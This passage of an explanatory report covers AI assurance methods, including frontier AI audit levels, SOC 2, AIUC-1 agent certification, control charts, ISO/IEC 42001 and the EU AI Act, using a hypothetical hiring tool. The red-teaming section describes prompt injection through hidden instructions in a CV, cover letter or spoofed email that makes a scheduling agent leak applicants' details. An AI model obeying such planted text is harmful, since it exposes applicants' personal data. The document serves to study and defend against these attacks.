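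Most of the individual protections worked as their designers intended, but they fitted together badly. The sensors guarded the keys while the PIN travelled along an unguarded wire. The researchers also found that "evaluated", unlike "certified", meant only that a laboratory had done some work. The British certifying body had not reviewed that work, and outsiders could not read the evaluation reports. The researchers partly blamed incentives, because a vendor chooses and pays its laboratory and has reason to prefer an undemanding one.

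A study of two terminals shows that an evaluator can check each of the parts and still miss an easy attack on the whole product. Two terminals are too few to establish how often evaluations fail.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models. The audits cover the company as well as its products, because a model can cause harm before its developer sells it. At each higher level, the auditor has to take less on trust.

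| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, plus a few internal documents. | Most of what the company states | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some access to the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, incident records, and interviews in several departments. | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
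| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring. | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, logs that reveal tampering, and unannounced inspections. | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

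At AAL-1, an auditor runs her own tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working code for a cyberattack, and tries to get past the model's safeguards. She can find glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not gaps between the documents and what staff actually do. She would also miss abilities that only a skilled user could draw out. The researchers concede that this work would not count as an audit under the standards of some other professions.

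An auditor at AAL-2 collects most of her evidence directly. She repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and checks that the model she examined is the one customers are using. This second check would have addressed one of the supermarket chain's worries, that a vendor might submit one version for assessment and sell another. She can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to deceive her could still hide an entire training run.

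The two highest levels are meant to deal with deliberate deception. AAL-3 depends partly on compute accounting, or tracking how a company uses its computer chips, so that the auditor would notice a large training run the company had not disclosed. Someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. At AAL-4, inspectors would visit without warning and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues based this level on arms control, and think governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

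Only AAL-1 was feasible when the researchers published, and their later dates are forecasts that depend on investment. They recommended that frontier developers start with AAL-1 and that the leading ones aim for AAL-2 in the near term. They estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading AI company but would be out of reach for many firms like the maker of the screening tool.

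As with the Common Criteria, a high level does not mean a safe system, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A higher level in this scheme usually means a wider scope as well as a deeper examination, much as a higher class in the Orange Book usually meant more functions as well as better evidence. The Common Criteria abandoned that combination. The researchers allow an audit to concentrate on particular areas, but a regulator who wanted very strong evidence on a single question, such as whether a company had secretly trained a model, would have to specify both the scope and the depth, because the level alone would not make them clear.

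### From payroll bureaus to SOC 2

Accountants became involved in security through outsourcing. When a company pays a bureau to run its payroll, the company's auditor needs to know whether the bureau's figures are reliable. A bureau with 200 clients doesn't want 200 auditors examining it, so one accountant examines its controls and writes a report for all of them. The American accountants' institute, now the AICPA, set rules for such reports in 1992 in a standard called SAS 70.

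Technology companies began showing SAS 70 reports to customers as proof of good security, although accountants had designed the reports for auditors of financial statements. In 2011 the AICPA introduced a family of reports called System and Organization Controls (SOC). SOC 1 keeps the original purpose. SOC 2 covers controls over the systems that process customers' data, and SOC 3 reports on the same controls for general readers, as the Journal of Accountancy explains.

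In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. (The AICPA calls its shared security criteria the "common criteria", but they are unrelated to the Common Criteria of ISO/IEC 15408.) The criteria are aims, such as restricting access to authorised people, and the company chooses its own controls to achieve them.

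In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company described its system fairly and designed suitable controls, as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, commonly six months or a year, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. Suppose the software company has a rule that it closes an employee's account within a day of the employee leaving. For a Type 1 report, the accountant could look at the rule and at how the company would apply it on 30 June. For a Type 2 report, she would sample the people who left between January and June and check when the company closed their accounts. A company that wrote all its rules in the last week of June could get a clean Type 1 report without having followed any of them for long.

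### Reading scope and exceptions

A careful reader of a SOC 2 report starts with the description of the system. The software company might include the servers that store applications but leave out the model that scores them. It might also leave out processing integrity, the category that covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, even though a buyer of a scoring tool may care about that most. If a cloud provider runs the servers, the company can exclude the provider's controls too, and the reader would then need the provider's own report to check them.

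The report may also list things the customer has to do. For example, the chain may have to tell the software company when a recruiter leaves. If the chain's managers forget, the recruiter's account may stay open even though the software company did nothing wrong. Companies often cover the months since the end of the report's period with a "bridge letter", but that is only their own statement.

An exception is a case where a control did not work as described. The accountant can still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for the failure or it was minor, so someone who reads only the opinion may miss it. Suppose she checked the accounts of 25 former employees and found that two had stayed open for three weeks after the employees left. If she chose the 25 at random from a large group, the control's true failure rate could be as high as about 23%, at 95% confidence. With no exceptions,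 it could still be as high as about 11%. The chain would want to know whether the two people could open applicants' files, whether they did, and whether the company has fixed the cause.

A few exceptions are not necessarily a bad sign, because they show that the accountant tested real cases and reported what she found. *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), a guide from the accounting firm Plante Moran, suggests checking whether a report reads like a generic template, whether a licensed accounting firm issued it, and how that firm did in its latest review by other accountants.

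### Reports that did not deserve trust

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, issued the digital certificates that web browsers use to recognise genuine websites. An outside auditor had certified it against the European standard for certificate issuers. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to create hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google that somebody then used to spy on people in Iran. The Dutch government published an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, which found outdated software on the public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, and a weak password protecting critical machines. These basic faults cast more doubt on the audit than a break-in alone would, since even good security can fail. People who relied on DigiNotar could not have learned of the faults from its audit certification.

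Auditors can also fabricate evidence of their work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers with fabricating documents to make its audits appear to meet the required standards. The firm's work had gone into more than 1,500 filings, and it agreed to pay $12 million to settle. These were financial audits, but readers of a SOC 2 report also depend on files that only the accountant has seen.

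Software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 and promise quick, cheap reports. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' fears that these promises would damage quality and objectivity. Another article in the AICPA magazine, *SOC engagements ethics risks with tool providers*, warns of contracts that limit an accountant's power to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

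In March 2026 an anonymous writer made accusations about the practices of Delve, a company that sells compliance software. TechInformed reported that Delve denied conducting audits or issuing "fake" SOC 2 reports, and said independent licensed auditors issued every opinion. Delve later offered customers free repeat audits. The dispute coincided with a malware attack involving LiteLLM, an AI software company whose website described it as "SOC-2 Type 2" certified. The dispute does not prove that any report was false, and neither does the attack, because a Type 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on stated controls over a past period, not a guarantee against intrusion. The word "certified" was also a mistake, because a SOC 2 report is not a certificate.

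### SOC 2 joined to AIUC-1

In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, announced a joint offering. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with a certificate under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

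AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, written before the joint offering, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser explains that an accredited auditor collects evidence each year and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent and repeats the tests every quarter. Sensiba, a firm that sells these audits, says the auditor reviews the code, configuration and logs of the agent in use. The tests consist of thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited.

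Suppose the software company adds an AI agent to its screening tool that reads applications and emails candidates to arrange interviews.

| | SOC 2 examination | AIUC-1 certification |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's controls over the systems that handle customers' data | The agent and the controls around it |
| Who does the work | An accounting firm | An accredited auditor collects evidence; AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate |
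| Timing | One date (Type 1) or a past period (Type 2) | An annual audit, with technical tests every quarter |
| What the chain might learn | Whether the company removed former employees' access to applicants' files | Whether hidden text in a CV can make the agent email one applicant's details to another |

Each half covers something the other could miss. A company with excellent passwords and backups may still have an agent that obeys hidden text. Even if the agent resists every trick, former employees may still be able to download the applicants' files.

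The chain would not learn from either half of the pairing whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job, or whether older applicants to its own shops get through at a fair rate. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements in AIUC-1's safety and society controls, which may sound as if they settle such questions. The pairing also doesn't cover how the chain's recruiters use the scores. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor can narrow the scope further by choosing which agent to submit and with which tools and data. It could certify its interview scheduler and leave out the model that rejects people. The pairing covers more than a SOC 2 report alone, but "comprehensive" is a poor description of it.

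The division between the halves may soon shift. In October the AICPA also published a draft of new SOC 2 criteria, with points for accountants to consider on AI governance, the monitoring of models, manipulated prompts, poisoned training data and automated decisions. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A separate proposal would change how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Under both sets of rules, an accountant would still report on a company's controls and would not have to attack its agent thousands of times.

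### Who profits from the scheme

AIUC has the most to gain, because it wrote AIUC-1, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that the certificate prepares customers for. Zeltser compares this to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings proved too generous. AIUC's founders reply that a careless certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay for losses from the agents they insure.

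That is a restraint credit rating agencies did not have, but it works only for losses that lead to insurance claims. If the scheduling agent leaks a customer's files, the software company may well claim. Good applicants whom the agent fails to invite to interview will probably never find out, so nobody will claim and AIUC will lose nothing.

Most of the favourable descriptions of AIUC-1 come from firms that earn money from it or have passed it. Accounting firms gain a new service to sell, and the AICPA gains work for its members. KPMG, which had its own agent certified, is joining the group of more than 250 security leaders that helps shape AIUC-1. Schellman's chief executive praised the joint offering in an opinion article, *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), which discloses that her firm sells AI assurance. Two of the people who proposed the AI Assurance Levels work at AIUC. Outsiders would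 have stronger evidence if AIUC published how many agents fail and how certified agents later compare with uncertified ones.

Vendors gain a certificate to show customers. That can benefit buyers too, if it spares each of them a separate inspection.

### What an attack adds

In adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming, an assessor looks for an input that makes a system do something it should not. For the scheduling agent, she might split hidden instructions between a CV and its cover letter, or write an email that appears to come from the head of recruitment. She is testing how the model, software and permissions work together, since the card terminals failed in how their parts combined. An agent with a weak model may be harmless if it has no access to other applicants' files.

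A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness. If a tester can repeatedly make an agent send out a stranger's address, the weakness exists, however many other tests the agent passes. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure, because the tester has tried only some of the possible attacks. Suppose half of all agents have a serious weakness, and testers would find it 60% of the time. Out of 100 agents, 50 are weak and the testers catch 30. Of the 70 that pass, 20 are weak, or 29%. If the testers would find the weakness only 20% of the time, 44% of the agents that pass are weak, compared with 50% of agents before testing.

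The number of scenarios does not show which of these cases applies. Thousands of attacks drawn from past incidents are a good check on whether an agent repeats known failures, but they cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet. An attacker also needs only one way in, can keep trying after the tester's contract ends, and can study the certified product at home. Quarterly tests shorten the time a new weakness goes unnoticed, but if the software company updates its agent every month, two out of three updates may reach customers before AIUC tests them.

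Readers can judge a failed attack better if they know how hard the testers tried. Common Criteria laboratories rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs, and certify resistance only up to a stated strength. A report on the scheduling agent could likewise state that two experienced testers spent ten days on it, with access to the source code and all safety filters on. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), a news item about a certified maker of audit software, mentions thousands of scenarios and tests at least every quarter, but neither figure would show how capable an attacker an agent can withstand.

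Companies usually repair what the testers find, and the next round of test results then looks better. Security specialists in the 1970s called this "penetrate and patch" and came to distrust it, because new teams of attackers kept finding holes in systems that earlier teams had helped to repair. The Orange Book therefore required a clear design from B2 upwards, so that evaluators could examine why a system should resist attack as well as whether it had. Engineers can provide such a design for the software around an AI agent, including the permissions that limit what it can do, but not yet for the language model inside it, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. To judge the model, assessors still rely mainly on evidence that attacks on it have failed.

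## Quality management and its certificates

An assessor who samples the screening tool's rejections, or attacks it with hidden text, finds faults that already exist. Factory inspection has the same limit. An inspector at the end of a production line can reject a bad telephone part, but the factory has already paid to make it, and the next hour's parts may be just as bad. Quality managers therefore also control how people and machines do the work. AI assurance has borrowed their charts, which show when a process has changed, and their certificates for organisations that manage their work in an orderly way.

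### Ordinary and special variation

Walter Shewhart sketched the first control chart in a memo at Bell in 1924. He started from the fact that results vary even when the process stays the same. A baker who follows the same recipe every day still gets loaves of slightly different weights, because the flour, the oven and the weather vary slightly. This is ordinary, or common-cause, variation. If the oven breaks and half the loaves come out raw, that is special-cause variation, and the baker can find the cause and fix it. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) applies the same distinction to AI in hospitals. Either kind of variation can lower a model's performance, so a hospital needs a statistical method to tell them apart.

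Suppose that each week the software company draws a random sample of 400 qualified applicants to the supermarket chain, and experienced recruiters recheck what the tool did with them. Over several months they find that it wrongly rejected 5% on average, or 20 people a week. Some weeks they find 16 and some weeks 25. A control chart shows how far chance alone could move the figure:

limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

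Here *p* is the average rate and *n* is the size of each sample. The square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a weekly rate typically falls from the average when only chance is at work. For the tool:

√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.0109

0.05 ± 3 × 0.0109 = 0.017 and 0.083

The company draws a line at 5% and limits at about 1.7% and 8.3%, then plots each week's rate. A week with 7 to 33 wrong rejections falls inside the limits.

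Shewhart chose three standard deviations as a practical compromise. If the tool's true rate stays at 5%, a weekly result will cross one of these limits about once in 440 weeks, or roughly every eight years. With limits at two standard deviations, the company would waste time investigating a false alarm about once in 20 weeks. Wider limits would reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of real faults.

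### A week at 9%

One week the recruiters find 36 wrong rejections, which is 9%. Something has probably changed, but the chart doesn't show what, or whether the fault is in the tool. The company should first check the measurement, because a new recruiter with more generous standards may have joined the recheck. It should then sort the 36 cases by job, shop, date and software version. If most came from a redesigned application form that calls licences "certificates", the company has a likely cause.

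In the meantime, the chain could have recruiters read every rejected application. Once the company has repaired the fault, somebody should also recheck all the applicants the tool rejected that week, since the 400 were only a sample. Feng and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to look for the root cause after an alarm and then decide whether to correct anything. They expect this work to involve the model's developer, medical staff, IT specialists and statisticians.

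A week at 1% also needs investigating. The tool may have improved, in which case the company will want to know why, or the recruiters may have started agreeing with it without reading the applications.

The chart is slower to reveal small changes. If the true rate rose from 5% to 7% and stayed there, the company would wait about seven weeks, on average, for a result above the upper limit. Engineers can catch such changes sooner with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses. The company could subtract 24 from each week's count of wrong rejections, add the result to a running total that never goes below zero, and investigate when the total passes 12. Counts of 27, 29, 28 and 30 would all fall within the chart's limits, but the running total would be 3, 8, 12 and then 18, so the company would investigate in the fourth week. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring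 using Statistical Process Control* (2024) compares the two methods on the inputs to medical AI in two simulated clinical settings. Limits at three standard deviations worked well for detecting single unusual images, while CUSUM was better at detecting gradual drift.

### When a stable rate is still too high

If the weekly results stay within the control limits for a year, the tool is stable, which means only that its error rate is predictable. It still rejects one qualified applicant in 20, or 2,000 of the chain's 40,000 qualified applicants a year. An assessor with a limit of 1% would tolerate at most 400. The company calculates the control limits from the tool's past record, whereas the 1% limit is somebody's judgement about what applicants and the chain should have to accept.

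Managers can easily misread a stable but bad process. They may demand an explanation for a week with 27 wrong rejections and praise the engineers after a week with 14, although chance explains both. If the engineers adjust the passing score after each bad week, they may make the results more erratic. To lower the average number of wrong rejections, they have to change the process itself, perhaps by retraining the model or sending more borderline applications to recruiters.

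After a real improvement, the company should calculate new limits. It should not recalculate them automatically every month, because they would then shift with a slow decline and fail to flag it. The study of imaging data favours adaptive limits because fixed thresholds go out of date. Adaptive limits make sense for inputs such as applicants' ages, which can change without anything being wrong, but a company that changes the limits on its error rate should have to record why.

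### Control charts in hospitals

Hospitals have tried these charts on AI systems in real settings. Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital, built a model to predict the results of blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, so that doctors could avoid ordering unnecessary ones. For *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (2023), Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues ran the model for a year on 3,035 emergency visits and charted its performance monthly. Their main measure was the chance that the model would rank a random patient with a positive culture above one with a negative culture. This averaged 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and always stayed within its limits. Hospital practice was changing during the pandemic, and the share of patients admitted fell outside its own limits. The researchers concluded that the model was stable and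 needed no correction.

However, the monthly score ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 without crossing a limit. The model saw about 250 visits a month, of which about 34 had positive cultures, so a moderate decline could have looked like chance variation. Doctors could not see the predictions during the study. Once they can, they may stop ordering cultures for patients with a low predicted risk, and the hospital would then no longer learn whether those predictions were right, just as the supermarket chain already cannot learn whether it was right about the applicants it rejects.

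The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 algorithms that its staff developed for medical images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how weekly counts for two of them fell to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because somebody had changed the description attached to them. The other, which outlines organs for radiation treatment, had stopped receiving images after a change to the hospital's computer systems. Staff repaired the first algorithm's connection and retired the second algorithm, which already had a suitable alternative in use. A third chart showed a sudden peak because a new user was approving results from the wrong algorithm, so the team improved its training materials.

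These problems all came from the systems and people around the models rather than from changes in the models, so retesting the models on old images would not have revealed them. Before the team began systematic monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such failures from radiologists who were waiting for missing results.

Another Mayo algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck, a task that took specialists a median of 44 minutes without its help and 19 minutes with it. The algorithm kept failing, but each failure looked like a separate problem until an annual review, when the team connected them with the large, thinly sliced images from a new type of scanner. The team stopped sending it such images and began developing a new model. Cook and colleagues were reporting on their own systems, and they mostly charted how often the algorithms ran and were used. Their report shows that the charts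 caught breakdowns, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch an algorithm that keeps running and becomes less accurate.

A hospital can chart an AI tool's accuracy only if it learns the right answers fairly soon. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* considers control charts unsuitable for that use because the true outcome comes too long after the prediction. It proposes comparing the pattern of the AI's results with a known reference instead. The software company could do something similar with the recruitment tool's scores, since nobody will know for a year how well this month's recruits do their jobs. A shift in the scores would show that something had changed, but the tool might still be working correctly on a different group of applicants.

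*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for separate statistical tests of whether the data have changed and whether performance has got worse. The Amsterdam results support this, since the patients changed but the model's measured performance did not. Many developers run neither test. The paper cites a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after deployment.

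### From charts to management systems

A control chart is useful only if someone has the job of reading it and the authority to act on it. The Mayo team had weekly emails, an IT team to receive fault reports, and a committee that required annual reviews. Arrangements like these make up a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to pursue an aim.

Most management systems follow a cycle called plan-do-check-act. It grew out of Shewhart's work and the lectures that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave in Japan from 1950. Suppose the software company wants to reduce its 5% error rate. It studies past errors, finds that the tool often misses foreign licences, and plans a change to how the tool reads them (plan). It tries the change at one retailer (do) and compares the new error rate with the old chart (check). If the rate has fallen, the company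 adopts the change everywhere and calculates new limits. If not, it drops the change and looks for another cause (act).

ISO 9001 applies this cycle to a whole organisation. A certified company must set quality objectives, decide who is responsible for them, control its suppliers and documents, audit itself, and correct the causes of failures. The standard sets no limit on defective products, so a maker of cheap umbrellas and a maker of aircraft parts can both hold the certificate, although their customers expect very different things.

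In December 2023 the international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which applies the same structure to organisations that develop, supply or use AI. The UK government groups it with process, management and governance standards, separately from those that set performance requirements.

### How a company gets certified

The software company first chooses the scope, meaning which products, activities and offices the system covers. It might include development of the screening tool but leave out the agent that schedules interviews. Senior managers then adopt an AI policy, set objectives and assign responsibilities.

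Next, the company carries out a risk assessment and an impact assessment. For the first, it considers what could stop it meeting its objectives, such as a supplier withdrawing the language model inside the tool. For the second, it considers what the tool could do to individuals, groups and society, such as denying qualified people the chance of a job. The impact assessment matters because many harms to applicants would not affect the company.

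The company then chooses its controls. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38, covering matters such as data quality, records of system events, and information for users. The company does not have to adopt them all, but it must write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the others. It may also add its own, such as the weekly recheck of 400 applicants.

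The company first audits itself, and its managers review the results. A certification body then audits it in two stages. Its auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the system. They might ask for the impact assessment for version 4.2, or the file on a week when the error rate reached 9%. If the company's rules require an investigation within five days and nobody opened one, the auditors will record a nonconformity. The company must correct a major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but a plan to correct a minor one may be enough.

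The certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit to check part of the management system, and they carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. The software company could release a dozen versions of the tool between two visits. The auditors would look at how the company approves new versions, perhaps following one or two through the records, but they would not test each one.

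### What the certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system within the stated scope, not the performance of the screening tool. The tool's error rate is stable at 5%. If the company's own objective is to keep the rate below 6%, and it measures the rate every week and investigates every alarm, the auditors may find nothing wrong. They could question whether the company had a sound reason for choosing 6%, but the standard contains no lower figure for them to impose.

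The chain's head of recruitment can still learn useful details from the certificate if she asks for more than the logo. She can check the scope to see whether the tool is included, and the statement of applicability to see which controls the company left out. She can also ask what error rate the company has set as its objective and what it did after its last two alarms. A company that runs a real management system can answer these questions from its files in an afternoon.

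### Do certificates change behaviour?

Most of the evidence concerns older standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

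These results are evidence that the certificate is more than an expensive badge. They do not show that adopters made better products, because Levine and Toffel did not measure product quality. A certificate may increase sales simply because large customers require it. Well-run companies may also be more likely to seek one, and matching companies on size, industry and past growth cannot fully remove that difference.

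Other researchers have found companies that hold a certificate but largely ignore the management system behind it. Olivier Boiral interviewed employees of certified organisations in Quebec for *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* (2003), and found that many of the organisations had adopted the standard superficially to satisfy outsiders. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified firms in China for *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), and found that how seriously a firm applied the standard depended on what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, and whether it expected them to punish failures. If AI companies behave similarly, the head of recruitment's questions could both inform her decision and affect how the software company runs its management system.

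ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so there has been no time for a long-term study of the companies certified to it. A useful study would compare the error rates and incidents of certified AI developers with those of similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. Wider research on AI assurance has not established that better processes lead to better results either. Kim and colleagues, whose method grades both process and outcome, rely on this widely accepted premise and say that testing it rigorously would take long-term studies in several fields. The premise is reasonable, since a company that never rechecks rejected applicants is unlikely to notice its mistakes, but how much a certificate adds is unknown.

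### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union has built quality management into its AI law. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment among the high-risk uses of AI. As the provider of a high-risk system, the software company would have to meet requirements such as those on data, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping, and complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool in the EU. The Act lets a provider exempt some systems on the high-risk list if it documents why they are not high-risk, but this exemption excludes systems that profile individuals, as the screening tool does.

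Article 17 of the Act requires the provider to run a quality management system that covers 13 aspects, including design control, testing, data management, the reporting of serious incidents and a record of who is accountable for what. The method is close to that of ISO/IEC 42001, but under Article 17 the company cannot choose all of its own aims, because the system must also ensure that the product complies with the law.

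These rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act a few weeks earlier in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities for the delay. The date and the assessor now depend on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from | Who assesses conformity |
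|---|---|---|
| Listed uses such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | 2 December 2027 | An outside body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards |
| AI in products that already have EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body |

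The outside assessors are called notified bodies, because national authorities notify the Commission of the organisations they have approved. The software company would assess the screening tool itself, without a notified body. It would check its own quality management system and technical documents, confirm that it had designed the tool as the documents describe, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. This is a first-party assessment, although the company makes its declaration under threat of fines and authorities can demand its files.

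Under self-assessment, a hiring tool can carry a CE mark without an independent assessor having examined it. The argument for allowing this is that few outside bodies are ready to examine such systems, and waiting for them would keep useful products off the market. Critics object that the company judges whether its own error rate is acceptable, and rejected applicants can rarely tell if it judged wrongly.

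The amended law also exempts many existing systems. If the company lawfully sells version 4.2 before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that version without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that updates its model every few months may soon lose the exemption, but it has an incentive to describe each update as minor. In 2028 the supermarket chain could therefore legally buy a tool that neither its maker nor anyone else has assessed under the Act.

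The rules are lighter for small firms. The European Parliament and Council made the quality management system proportionate to the provider's size, and extended a simplified version, previously limited to the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones. Providers must still reach the level of protection the Act requires. A company with 30 employees may not need a separate quality department, but its tool can harm as many applicants as a large company's.

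The law may also help assessors get information from suppliers, which they often struggle to do. The firm that supplies the language model inside the tool must agree in writing with the software company on what information and technical access it will provide. If the chain later modified the tool so heavily that the chain itself became the provider, the software company would have to hand over documents, explain known failures and allow the access needed for testing.

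### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, for example, but does not specify how to measure it for a hiring tool. Much of that detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. The European Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write one, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat it as complying with the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may choose another method, but it has to show that the method meets those requirements.

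Only one of these AI standards is ready. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to finish them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. Both bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The completed standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system in Article 17. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new technology rules, says it was published in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. The others were still in development that month.

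EN 18286 gives companies a clear way to meet Article 17, but following it creates no presumption that a company's tool is accurate, secure or properly supervised, because those requirements are in other articles. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect in announcing that "this standard changes everything". The delay in harmonised standards also affects who does the checking. Until the ones it needs exist, or the Commission writes substitutes, a biometrics company cannot choose to assess itself and will need a notified body.

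An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a presumption of conformity either. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the EU's AI Office found in 2024 that the international standard did not fully match the Act, so the Europeans wrote their own standard. Certified companies need not start again. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* explains that they can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations. BSI has a commercial interest here, since it sells both the standard and certification, but the existing system and the obligations do overlap. The software company could, for instance, keep its rules for approving new versions and add the legal duties that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves out, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

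Because harmonised standards have legal effect, it matters who writes them. Committees of experts do much of the writing, and companies can afford to send people more easily than charities or groups representing job applicants can. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

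### Monitoring after the sale

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use, which it calls post-market monitoring. The Commission was going to impose a single template for the monitoring plan, but the European Parliament and Council removed its power to do this so that companies could adapt their plans. They told the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027 instead.

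The weekly control chart would fit well in such a plan. The software company could write down the sample size, the limits, who receives an alarm and how soon they must act. It should also set a maximum acceptable error rate, which the chart does not supply. The software company needs the chain's applications and decisions for the recheck, so the two companies should agree on access before the chain signs the contract.

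## Assurance cases that join the evidence in one argument

Suppose the software company sends the supermarket chain a folder of evidence containing another retailer's bias audit, a clean SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the test in which the tool rejected none of 299 qualified applicants. Each document may be sound, but the audit covered version 4.1, the SOC 2 report leaves out the model, the certificate covers the company's routines, and the 299 people applied to other employers. The head of recruitment wants to know whether she can use version 4.2 to hire warehouse staff, and she can't tell from any one of these documents or from the number of them.

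An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. AI assurance takes the method mainly from safety engineering, the work of preventing accidents in systems such as reactors and aircraft. Safety engineering is therefore a fourth source, beside accounting, cyber security and quality management. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

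### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept, such as "the tool wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants". Evidence is the material that supports it, here the 299 clean tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is something the author takes as true without showing that it is, such as that next year's applicants will resemble this year's.

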